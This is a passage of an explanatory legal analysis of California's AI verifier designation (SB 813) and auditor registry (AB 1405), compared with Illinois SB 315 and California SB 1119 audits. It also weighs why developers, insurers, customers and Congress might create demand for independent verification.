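While suspended, Tamarack loses only its designation. It can still sell risk assessments, because SB 813 does not require a designation for that work. The agency should have called the hospital group in April, as soon as its nurse found the six messages, because patients were still using the chatbot while officials decided what to do about Tamarack.

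## When a verifier must also register as an AI auditor

A verifier without an SB 813 designation can still sell risk assessments, but compliance audits will be more tightly controlled. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 (Chapter 178, Statutes of 2026) prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The chaptered text is in CalMatters' record of the bill.

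The ban covers voluntary audits as well as compulsory ones, so a firm must register even if a developer hires it only as a precaution. Under the 2025 version, auditors had to register only for audits required by state law, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) noted that no law yet required any. The final version has no such limit.

Read literally, the ban could stop a developer's own staff from auditing its compliance. It applies to any "person", and the definition of a covered AI audit is not limited to audits by outsiders. But only those who assess AI "on behalf of a third party" count as AI auditors and can register, so an internal team could never comply. The Legislature almost certainly did not mean to outlaw internal audits, and the agency should confirm this in its regulations.

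### Getting a registration number

To register, an auditor must give the agency:

- its business name and contact details
- a list of the California laws and regulations under which it conducts covered audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, from which it may redact trade secrets

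The procedure must refer to any standards the auditor applies and describe the basis for any claims about how accurate, reliable or valid its methods are. For example, a firm that claims to catch 95% of unreported incidents has to explain how it arrived at that figure. The July 2025 version was stricter, requiring documents to substantiate such claims and enough detail for an outsider to judge whether the firm's audits met industry standards.

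The agency gives each auditor a registration number and publishes it with the auditor's information. The auditor must show the number on all advertising for covered audits. If a change makes the published information materially wrong or incomplete, the auditor has 90 days to update it.

Auditors also pay an annual fee, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the program. The agency estimated that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees from 100 registered auditors had to cover that, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which would drive out most small firms. The law sets no minimum fee, so the agency could charge much less if the Legislature paid the rest.

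The start date could also disrupt audits already in progress. The registry is due on the day the ban begins, and the agency does not have to issue numbers any earlier. No clause exempts work in progress, so a firm halfway through an audit on 31 December 2028 would need to be registered by the next day. The agency can avoid this by opening the registry a few months early, which AB 1405 allows.

### What an audit report must contain

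Registered auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Each audit team must collectively have the necessary skills, including any specialized expertise. Auditors must also follow AB 1405's rules on conflicts of interest.

Unlike SB 813, AB 1405 specifies what a verifier's report must include. The examples below come from an imaginary audit of how a developer reports safety incidents under SB 53.

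| Required content | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope and objectives | Whether the developer reported incidents on time between January and June 2029 |
| Results and supporting documents | Two of 11 reports were late, according to the attached logs |
| Ways to fix each deficiency, if appropriate | Appoint someone to file reports at weekends |
| Whether the developer followed its own safety standards, within the audit's scope | Staff skipped two of the six monthly reviews that its framework promises |
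| Limitations, including gaps in evidence or access | The developer withheld its security team's messages |
| Signed and dated statement that the audit complied with AB 1405 | The auditor's signature |

A compliance auditor will have to describe any material gaps in its access, at least to the client, and this may be the most useful requirement. METR, by contrast, had to rely on its agreement with Anthropic for the right to disclose that the company had redacted evidence.

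The report goes only to the audited company. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, so a developer could keep a damning audit secret. The auditor must keep the report and the evidence behind it for at least ten years, which would help the state if it investigated later.

The 2025 version also limited when auditors could disclose a client's confidential information. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, removed those limits in August 2026, so most clients will have to rely on their contracts and general law to protect that information.

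### Complaints and removal

Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency must keep each report for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years, and share it with other state agencies when they need it for enforcement.

If an employee has reasonable cause to believe that an auditor they work for is breaking AB 1405, the auditor may not stop them from using the website or going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and it may not punish them for doing so. TechNet and other trade groups told the Senate Judiciary Committee that federal law and California's Labor Code already protected such employees, and that overlapping rules would confuse people. Most of the protection was probably not new, but repeating it does little harm.

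After receiving a report, the agency may investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs. A violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the registry and referring the case to the Attorney General. Before removal, the agency must give the auditor written notice of the reasons and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the decision.

These rules would have helped with Tamarack Review, the imaginary IVO that misreported how many answers its nurses had marked. If Tamarack had done this in a compliance audit, the former employee would have had a complaint form, the agency could have demanded the timesheets, and Tamarack would have had a right to reply.

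AB 1405 provides for no routine inspections and sets no fines. Its enforcement section covers only registered auditors, so the law has no specific penalty for someone who audits without registering. The Attorney General could probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each unlawful business act.

### The route for licensed accountants

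Accountants must register, pay the fee, file a procedure and keep their records like other AI auditors. But AB 1405 treats them as meeting its requirements on report contents, independence and competence if they follow the state's accountancy law and the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The same applies to an accounting firm's other employees when they work within the scope of its permit.

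(The bill's official digest describes part of this exemption as covering information reported to the agency. The text actually refers to the audit report, which goes to the client.)

If the agency determines that an accountant in good standing has broken AB 1405, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This order is odd because the agency must decide that a violation occurred before the Board investigates, and the agency's own power to investigate seems not to cover accountants. The agency can probably still remove an accountant from the registry, since the removal clause has no exception for them.

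The main argument for a separate route is that accountants already have a regulator that can take away their licenses. In 2025 the California Board of Accountancy warned of "overlapping regulatory responsibilities" and higher costs, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The Board was also uneasy about competitors with lighter rules. Its Legislative Committee discussed the standards for AI auditors who are not accountants, according to Starbridge's *California Board of Accountancy Legislative Committee Legislative Committee Meeting*.

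The main argument against it is that accountants' rules were not written for AI. Their code forbids them from taking on work they cannot do competently. But the Board would have to judge whether a team understood, say, a model's safeguards, and the Board has no obvious expertise in that.

The exemption also covers any further professional standards that the agency adopts. Suppose the agency later requires every team auditing a frontier developer to include someone who has tested frontier models. An accounting firm could argue that following its own profession's rules was enough. A better exemption would spare accountants the duplicate ethics rules but hold them to any new technical ones. The separate route makes most sense for checking records such as incident logs, work that accountants do well.

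### Whether a registry could mislead buyers

A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce told a Senate committee in July 2025 that a registry without quality standards could do more harm than good, because it would encourage poor audits and breed distrust, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI auditors to financial auditors and called the bill a good first step. The comparison somewhat supports the Chamber's argument, because financial auditors have to pass exams.

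Committee staff had given a better reply in April, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). They noted that developers' tests of their own systems were just as unregulated, and expected auditing standards to improve as audits became more common. To illustrate the trouble with self-policing, they cited American Airlines, whose booking program in the 1980s listed the airline's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president defended this as the reason for building the program, so an internal test would presumably have found that it worked as intended.

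This is a good argument for outside audits, but it does not address the Chamber's worry that buyers will trust a bad auditor because it is on a state list. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, wanted the registry so that businesses new to auditing could find someone to hire, but those businesses are the least able to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

The Senate Appropriations Committee shelved the bill in August 2025 and released it a year later. Bauer-Kahan then rewrote much of it on 25 August 2026, and several of her changes partly answered the Chamber:

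- The start date moved from 2027 to 2029, which leaves more time for standards to develop.
- Auditors must assign competent teams and disclose the limits of their work.
- The agency may investigate auditors, remove them and adopt further professional standards.
- The agency must publish a prominent notice that registration is not an endorsement.

None of these changes requires the agency to test an auditor's skill, and no clause expressly lets it reject a complete registration. A bookkeeping firm with no AI specialists could easily register. It would break the competence rule only if it took on an audit that its staff could not do, and enforcement would then depend on someone noticing and complaining.

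The registration number could make matters worse. California building contractors must also show a license number in their advertising, but they normally need four years' experience and must pass an exam to get one. A buyer could easily assume that an AI auditor's number means something similar. The notice about endorsement will be on the agency's website, where someone reading an advertisement may never see it. The agency could use its power over professional conduct to require the same notice in advertisements.

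In August 2026 the Business Software Alliance objected more broadly that a general framework for auditors could commit the state to independent audits before lawmakers had identified the problem to solve. This objection is less persuasive, because AB 1405 does not require any company to have an audit. On 30 August the Senate passed the bill 29 to 10, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 60 to 6.

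### Registration and designation compared

Registration mainly records who does compliance audits and binds them to certain rules, while designation is a judgment that an organization is good at assessing risk.

| Question | Registration under AB 1405 | Designation under SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| What work is it for? | Compliance audits | Risk assessments |
| Is it compulsory for that work? | Yes, from 2029 | No |
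| Does the agency judge the applicant's skill? | No | Yes |
| Is there a fee? | Yes, every year | None in the law |
| Does the law guarantee a hearing before removal? | It guarantees notice and a chance to respond | No |
| What happens after removal? | The auditor must stop doing covered audits | The organization can keep assessing risks |

Registration should be much easier to get than designation, but losing it would do more damage to a business that relies on compliance work. Neither status confers the other, so a verifier that wants both will have to file twice with the same agency, although the agency could let it reuse its documents.

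### Whether an IVO has to audit compliance

The chaptered text of SB 813 on GovBuddy leaves some doubt about whether an organization that only assesses risk, such as the imaginary Juniper Street Labs, can become an IVO. The law's definition of an AI auditor seems to rule this out, while section 8898.4 seems to allow it by not requiring compliance audits "in order to register with the agency". The word "register" is puzzling because SB 813 does not require IVOs to register.

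If the definition takes priority, only compliance auditors can become IVOs, and from 2029 every IVO will also need to be registered under AB 1405. This reading has some support, because courts normally apply a law's own definitions. But it leaves the clause in section 8898.4 with almost no purpose, which courts try to avoid.

"Register" could also refer to the AB 1405 registry, since the same agency runs it and AB 1405 also describes auditors as registering "with the agency". The clause would then mean that an IVO may join the registry without doing compliance audits. But AB 1405 already allows this, because it defines an AI auditor as anyone who assesses an AI system for someone else. Oddly, this definition makes Juniper Street an AI auditor under the law on compliance audits but perhaps not under the law on risk assessment.

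"Register" is probably left over from an earlier draft and means "be designated". CalMatters' record of SB 813 shows that the 24 August version called for reports from a "registered IVO" after its "initial registration". McNerney changed these words to "designated" and "designation" two days later, but the clause in section 8898.4 kept the old verb. On this reading, Juniper Street can become an IVO without doing any compliance work, and it has to join the AB 1405 registry only if it wants to start doing that work.

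The definition of an AI auditor covers only legal compliance, probably because McNerney removed the safety standards from SB 813. In the version that California Assembly committee staff analyzed in the summer of 2026, a covered audit could be either a check of legal compliance or an assessment against the advanced safety standard. An organization that did only the advanced assessments was an AI auditor under that version.

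The minimum criteria for designation also support this reading, since they concern skill in assessing risk and do not mention knowledge of state law. Until the agency confirms this reading in the criteria, a rival or a disgruntled client could challenge an IVO's designation. A cautious applicant could do one small compliance audit before applying, though from 2029 it would have to register as an AI auditor first.

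### Four jobs

| Job | Does the verifier need to register from 2029? | Does designation matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluation of a model's biological risks | Probably not | Yes, as evidence of skill, but it is not required |
| Audit of whether a large frontier developer follows its SB 53 framework | Yes | Not legally, though the skills behind it may help |
| Child-safety audit required by California law | Yes, with a possible exception for earlier laws | Only if the law requiring the audit calls for an IVO |
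| Audit required only by Illinois law | Probably not | Not under California law |

The biological evaluation is the hardest to classify. A tester who measures how much a model could help someone grow a virus is assessing risk. But a large frontier developer must comply with its own SB 53 framework, which may promise safeguards against biological misuse. A tester who tries to defeat those safeguards is examining something the developer needs in order to comply with state law. Read literally, AB 1405 could cover that work even if the tester has no interest in compliance.

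The purpose of the work is a better guide to whether a verifier must register. Auditors have to list the laws "under which" they conduct covered audits, and an Assembly analysis in CalMatters' record of AB 1405 describes the bill as applying to audits "conducted to assess compliance with state law". A tester who reports only how often a developer's safeguards failed should not need to register, but one who also concludes that the developer broke its framework probably should. The agency can settle this by regulation. Until it does, a verifier that tests frontier developers' safeguards would be prudent to register, unless the fee is very high.

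A registered auditor without a designation can lawfully perform the entire SB 53 audit. If the framework promises ten tests of a model's hacking ability before release, any careful auditor can check that the developer ran ten, but judging the quality of those tests takes the kind of skill that designation is meant to recognize. A smaller developer that voluntarily writes a framework has no duty under SB 53 to follow it, so an audit of that framework alone would not normally require registration.

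Whether a child-safety auditor must register depends partly on dates. In September 2026, Newsom signed several laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). From 2029, an outside auditor who checks whether a chatbot obeys those limits will need to register under AB 1405, even if no law requires the audit. But AB 1405 must not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" an audit required by another law that becomes operative before AB 1405's own "effective dates". If a law made child-safety audits compulsory from 2028, the auditors could argue that they never had to register. The clause was more likely meant to keep such audits going while no registry existed, but its wording gives the auditors a reasonable case.

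An audit of compliance with Illinois law should fall outside AB 1405 because "state law" in a California statute normally means California law, and the registration form covers only California laws. A Sacramento firm could therefore do such an audit for a developer without registering. If the developer also asked the firm to check its SB 53 framework, the firm would have to register before offering to do so.

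## Why a developer would hire a verifier

SB 813 does not require any company to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), so designation or registration does not by itself bring a verifier any work. A developer will hire one only if it expects some benefit. It might want evidence for a future lawsuit, need an audit under another law, or hope to satisfy an insurer or a cautious customer.

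### An audit as evidence

The only legal benefit SB 813 offers is in section 8898.4(b), which GovBuddy reproduces. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This protects a developer much less than the abandoned liability shield would have, and either side in the lawsuit can use it.

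Suppose a company sells an app that answers questions about pool chemicals. In 2029, the app tells a customer to pour acid into a bucket of chlorine, and the gas damages her lungs. To win a negligence case, she has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused her injury. A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars the company from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so the case will depend largely on what the company did before the accident.

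In one scenario, an IVO had tested the app six months earlier with 1,500 questions about mixing chemicals. It found two dangerous answers, the company fixed the fault behind them, and the IVO found no more when it tried new questions. The company can tell the jury that it paid outside experts to look for exactly this danger and acted on their findings. The customer's lawyer will look for gaps in the testing. If the customer asked her question in Spanish and the IVO tested only in English, the report will help the company much less.

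Suppose instead that the IVO did test Spanish and found dangerous answers to 14 of 400 questions. It advised the company to switch off Spanish until it had fixed the problem, and the company ignored the advice. At that 3.5% failure rate, 2,000 such questions a month would produce about 70 dangerous answers. The report is now the customer's best evidence, because it shows that the company knew of the danger and had an easy way to avoid it. It could also support punitive damages, which California allows if she proves by clear and convincing evidence that the company's managers consciously disregarded people's safety.

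A developer that intends to fix the problems a verifier finds can therefore benefit from the clause, but one that expects problems and doesn't plan to act on them has a reason not to hire a verifier.

A company might try to avoid this problem by having its lawyers hire the verifier and then claiming that the report is confidential legal work. Capital One tried something similar after a data breach in 2019, but a federal court ordered it to hand over its investigators' report because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons. Even if a company kept its report confidential, it could not normally show the jury only the favorable parts.

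#### Whether a risk assessment counts

The clause refers to "an audit", but SB 813 mostly describes an IVO's work as assessing risk. A party that wanted to keep a risk assessment out of court could argue that only a check of legal compliance counts as an audit.

The broader reading is better because the evidence clause does not use the defined term "covered AI audit," which the same section uses for compliance work. The agency must also consider misrepresentations in an IVO's "audit reports" when it decides whether to remove the IVO, which suggests that an IVO's main product is an audit.

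It is harder to tell which standards count. The clause dates from July 2026, when a commission was going to write standards for AI systems. Under the signed law, the agency identifies existing standards while drafting its criteria for verifiers. No audit can qualify until the agency has identified at least one. If it surveys 40 documents, a lawyer could argue that it has "identified" all 40, including those it rejected. If it identifies only standards on verifiers' independence and record-keeping, an IVO could follow them perfectly while running poor tests. The agency should publish a list of the standards it considers suitable for this purpose.

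An accounting firm without an IVO designation could give its client the same benefit by following the same standard, because the clause does not require an IVO to have done the audit. The clause also covers defendants who use AI but did not develop it, so a hardware chain that put the pool app on its website could cite an audit the developer had paid for.

The benefit is small in any case, because California courts already admit relevant evidence unless another rule excludes it. A judge would probably have let the jury hear about the pool company's assessment without SB 813. The clause mostly removes the need to argue about relevance. Other obstacles remain, such as the hearsay rule, which could require the IVO's testers to testify if the company wanted to use their report to prove that the app was safe. The customer could introduce the IVO's warning more easily, because she could use it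 to show what the company knew, whether or not the IVO was right.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

A law that requires audits should create much steadier demand. Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first state law to require audits of frontier developers. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July.

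Illinois's SB 315 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must hire an independent auditor. They must do so every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, suggests a trial audit before the requirement takes effect.

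The text of the Illinois act on the General Assembly's website requires an audit of compliance only with "this Section", which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours is in a separate section, so an auditor could apparently give a developer a clean report without checking whether it had reported any incidents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) instead describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole act.

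The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer has to provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, but it can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

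The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including failure to have an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. The embarrassment of a missing or damning report would probably hurt a developer more than the penalty, since the public will know which companies should have published one.

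New York City's experience suggests that this kind of visibility matters. Since 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because employers can often decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. Frontier developers will find it much harder to argue that they are not covered in Illinois, because the thresholds there are numerical and only a few companies are near them.

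#### What an IVO could offer in Illinois

A California-designated IVO can do the audit under SB 315 if it meets the Illinois rules on competence and independence. SB 315 does not require one or give one any special status.

A California designation could still help. Illinois does not approve auditors in advance, so the developer has to judge whether its auditor has "demonstrated competence", and the attorney general could later disagree. The developer could defend its choice by pointing out that California had already examined the auditor's technical staff. This would not settle the matter, because California designates IVOs to assess risk and the Illinois audit concerns compliance.

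Latham & Watkins expected the rules to severely limit the number of qualified auditors at first, because few firms have both audit experience and safety expertise. A developer could get both by hiring an accounting firm that subcontracts the technical work to an IVO. But if the California agency posts its criteria in May 2027 and takes six months to review the first applications, developers will probably have chosen their first Illinois auditors before many IVOs exist.

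### Child-safety audits in California

California has its own compulsory audit under SB 1119 (Adam's Law), which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, the day after he signed SB 813. The law covers companion chatbots, which can hold humanlike conversations and meet a user's social needs. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) includes the chaptered text, but the summary above it describes an annual report by the attorney general that the final law does not require.

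Most of SB 1119 applies only to companies that let children use their chatbots. The bill exempts chatbots that colleges offer only for education and those that employers offer only to staff. Companies with revenue below $500 million in the previous year do not need an audit until 2032. That group probably includes most firms that make only companion apps.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 1119 |
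|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit? | Large frontier developers | Companies offering companion chatbots to children, at first only those with revenue of $500 million or more |
| When is the first one? | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's launch if later |
| How often after that? | Every year | Every two years, and before a major change that increases the risk to children |
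| Who sees the report? | The public, with redactions | The attorney general, for cause; the public sees a summary |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional |
| Does it require an IVO? | No | No |

The California penalties could be much larger, up to $50 million for a negligent violation that affected 10,000 children. A child who suffers actual harm from certain violations can also sue, whereas SB 315 gives individuals no right to sue.

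SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section. One sets rules on auditors' competence, independence and fees, but applies only if AB 1405, the law that creates the auditor registry, did not pass. AB 1405 passed and, like most California laws, takes effect the following 1 January, so the other version applies. That version omits those rules, presumably because AB 1405 has similar ones.

(A lawyer might argue that AB 1405 does not really "take effect" until 2029, when registration becomes compulsory. That would produce an absurd result, because neither version of the audit section would then apply and no company would need an audit.)

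However, the first audits are due by 1 January 2029, the same day registration becomes compulsory, so a company that finishes its audit in November 2028 could use an unregistered auditor to whom AB 1405's detailed rules do not yet apply. SB 1119 would still require the auditor to be "independent", but anyone arguing that, say, a bonus for a clean report was unlawful would have to rely on that one word. Opening the registry early would help only if companies chose registered auditors voluntarily. The Legislature could fix this by applying both versions' independence rules to audits before 2029.

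SB 1119 does not mention IVOs. An IVO could do the bill's audits, but from 2029 it would have to register first. A company can reuse an audit required by another law if the scope is substantially similar, but a voluntary IVO assessment would not qualify.

IVOs may find more suitable work in another part of SB 1119. From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it launches a new companion chatbot or substantially changes an existing one. It must describe its methods, justify any decision to rely only on public benchmarks, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. The company can do all this itself, but it might well pay an IVO that specializes in child safety to design the tests. AB 1405 would then prevent that IVO from auditing its own work.

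### Insurers

No IVO exists yet, so there is no direct evidence that insurers, customers or investors want one. The best evidence comes from similar services, and for insurers it is moderately encouraging.

Some insurers already assess AI before covering it. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and examines a model before offering cover. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out if a model performs much worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. But the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that three other insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

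A company may find an assessment well worth the cost if it cannot get insurance without one. A discount alone is less likely to persuade a company to hire an IVO. Suppose insurance for the pool app costs $400,000 a year and an IVO charges $150,000. The insurer would have to cut the premium by 37.5% for the assessment to pay for itself in one year, and the company might need another assessment after the next big update.

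Insurers may also prefer their own assessors to one the customer chose. That would reduce demand for IVOs among developers, but insurers could hire IVOs themselves, since SB 813 does not require the assessed company to pay. An insurer loses money if an assessor misses a danger, so it has a better reason than the developer to want an honest report. UL, the product-testing organization, is a precedent. It began in 1894 with funding from fire insurers worried about electricity.

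### Business customers

Business customers have created a large market for other voluntary reports. Many American companies won't buy online software until the seller shows them a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the seller's security controls. No general law requires the report. AI companies have also sought voluntary certification. Amazon's cloud business was certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, in 2024, and Anthropic was certified in January 2025.

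These examples show that AI companies will pay for an outside opinion that helps them sell. They are weaker evidence that customers want to know how dangerous a model is. A purchasing department may just want a document for its files. Such customers would encourage IVOs to be cheap and quick.

A developer can make verification affordable by spreading the cost across its customers. A $300,000 assessment of a tutoring program is far too expensive for one school district, but if the developer buys it once and 600 districts rely on it, the cost is $500 per district.

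Frontier developers have cheaper options than hiring an IVO. METR does not charge the companies it examines, though it accepts free computing from them. Latham & Watkins noted that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. A developer that can get reviews from METR and the federal government for little more than staff time and computing may see no reason to pay an IVO. It might still hire one if customers wanted a verifier with an official designation, or if METR was too busy.

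### Investors and the state as a buyer

The evidence on investors is weaker. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, 37.5% of votes supported a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. That was a high share for a shareholder proposal that lost, but Apple would have written the report itself, with no outside assessment. Federal securities law requires public companies to have their accounts audited but has no equivalent rule for the risks of their AI models.

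Investors could become more interested in independent verification now that a frontier developer's shares trade publicly. Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. An outside assessment could support such a statement or show that it was misleading, and a company's lawyers will consider both possibilities.

The State of California could create more demand for IVOs than investors could. SB 813 gives bidders for state contracts no advantage for using an IVO. Under the state's existing rules for buying generative AI, sellers disclose their use of it and state departments assess the risk. The Department of General Services, which manages much of the state's purchasing, belongs to the same agency that will designate IVOs. The department could probably give bidders credit for an IVO's assessment in technology contracts, where the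 state already considers quality as well as price.

The federal government has done something similar with cloud computing through a program called FedRAMP. Companies that want to sell cloud services to federal agencies generally pay an accredited assessor to examine their security. They can refuse, but they lose the agencies' business. A California version would make most sense for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who receives benefits. If the state required an assessment for every product that contained AI, small sellers would struggle and IVOs would have a long queue.

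### Proposals in Congress

Congress could create far more demand for verifiers than any of these buyers, or could make California's designation largely redundant for frontier developers. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, IVOs would audit large frontier developers twice a year and have some protection from lawsuits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. SB 813 gives IVOs no such protection, so some verifiers might prefer the federal scheme.

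The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license the draft's IVOs, which agrees with the California Assembly committee's account. IAPP described them as "state-licensed", but that appears to be wrong. Under federal licensing, a California designation would at most be useful background in an application, though it might lead directly to federal work if states issued the licenses.

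The draft also proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Nextgov, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). It met opposition from both parties. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House Democrats, declined to support it the day it came out, and Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

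On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Trahan among the cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Fathom (2026) called it the most complete federal framework yet for third-party verification, though Fathom has a stake in the idea because it sponsored SB 813 and promoted similar bills elsewhere.

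By early December, Trahan had proposed a revised version. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the revision would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but it would not set binding federal safety standards or override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Checks on frontier developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
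| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits twice a year by IVOs | Overrides state AI laws for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Sets uniform national standards |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, December 2026 | Evaluations under a new federal regulator | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

None of these is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

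#### What a federal law would do to California's scheme

A federal override would probably do less direct harm to SB 813 than to the laws that might bring IVOs work. SB 813 places no duties on developers, so a ban on state regulation of frontier developers might not affect it. The same ban could suspend SB 53 and the Illinois audits, in which case IVOs would keep their designations but lose some of their most likely clients. The effect would depend on the wording, since a ban that covered every state law on AI could remove SB 813 too.

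Illinois's SB 315 lets developers follow a designated federal law instead of the state law, but only if the federal law requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York also accept equivalent federal standards, but without the audit condition.

If a federal law left state schemes alone, CAISI could treat a California designation as evidence of competence, much as an Illinois developer might, and reduce the work of examining applicants. If Congress chose different qualifications, the agency could revise its criteria to match. California would still have a separate role in assessing ordinary systems, such as tutoring programs and hiring software, which the frontier bills do not cover.

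### Conflicting rules or a common baseline

Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 partly because it expected them to add to regulatory fragmentation. TechNet had the same worry about Ohio's HB 628 and Connecticut's SB 5, which also concern independent verification. A verifier working in several states might eventually need a separate approval from each. HB 628 will lapse unless it passes by 31 December 2026, when Ohio's two-year legislative session ends.

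OpenAI takes the opposite view. Lehane described a "reverse federalism" in which similar state laws would become a national baseline, and added that harmonizing the rules should not mean freezing them. OpenAI also supports independent audits in a Massachusetts frontier safety bill.

So far, the frontier laws support OpenAI's view. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and have in effect created a national standard. (Levi and colleagues list a higher injury threshold for New York, apparently taken from the law before it was amended.) Some differences remain. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A developer can meet both deadlines by reporting everything within 72 hours.

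SB 813 and SB 315 also use almost identical sentences to prohibit making "any payment or the amount of any payment" to a verifier depend on the result. A developer could therefore use the same fee clause in both states.

A developer can't satisfy every state by following the strictest rule if the states require different things. If one state required a licensed accountant and another required someone who had tested frontier models, a developer might have to hire two verifiers for much the same work. California and Illinois have avoided this conflict because SB 813 is voluntary and Illinois does not require a particular credential. It could arise if California made IVOs compulsory and Illinois began licensing its own auditors.

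The Alliance's objection is more persuasive for companies that sell ordinary AI products. A company that sells a résumé-screening program may already have customers in New York City who need a bias audit, and the city's rules specify how to compare selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. A California IVO might examine different risks, such as whether the program rejects people with gaps in their work history. One verifier could do both jobs, but the company would still pay for two sets of tests.
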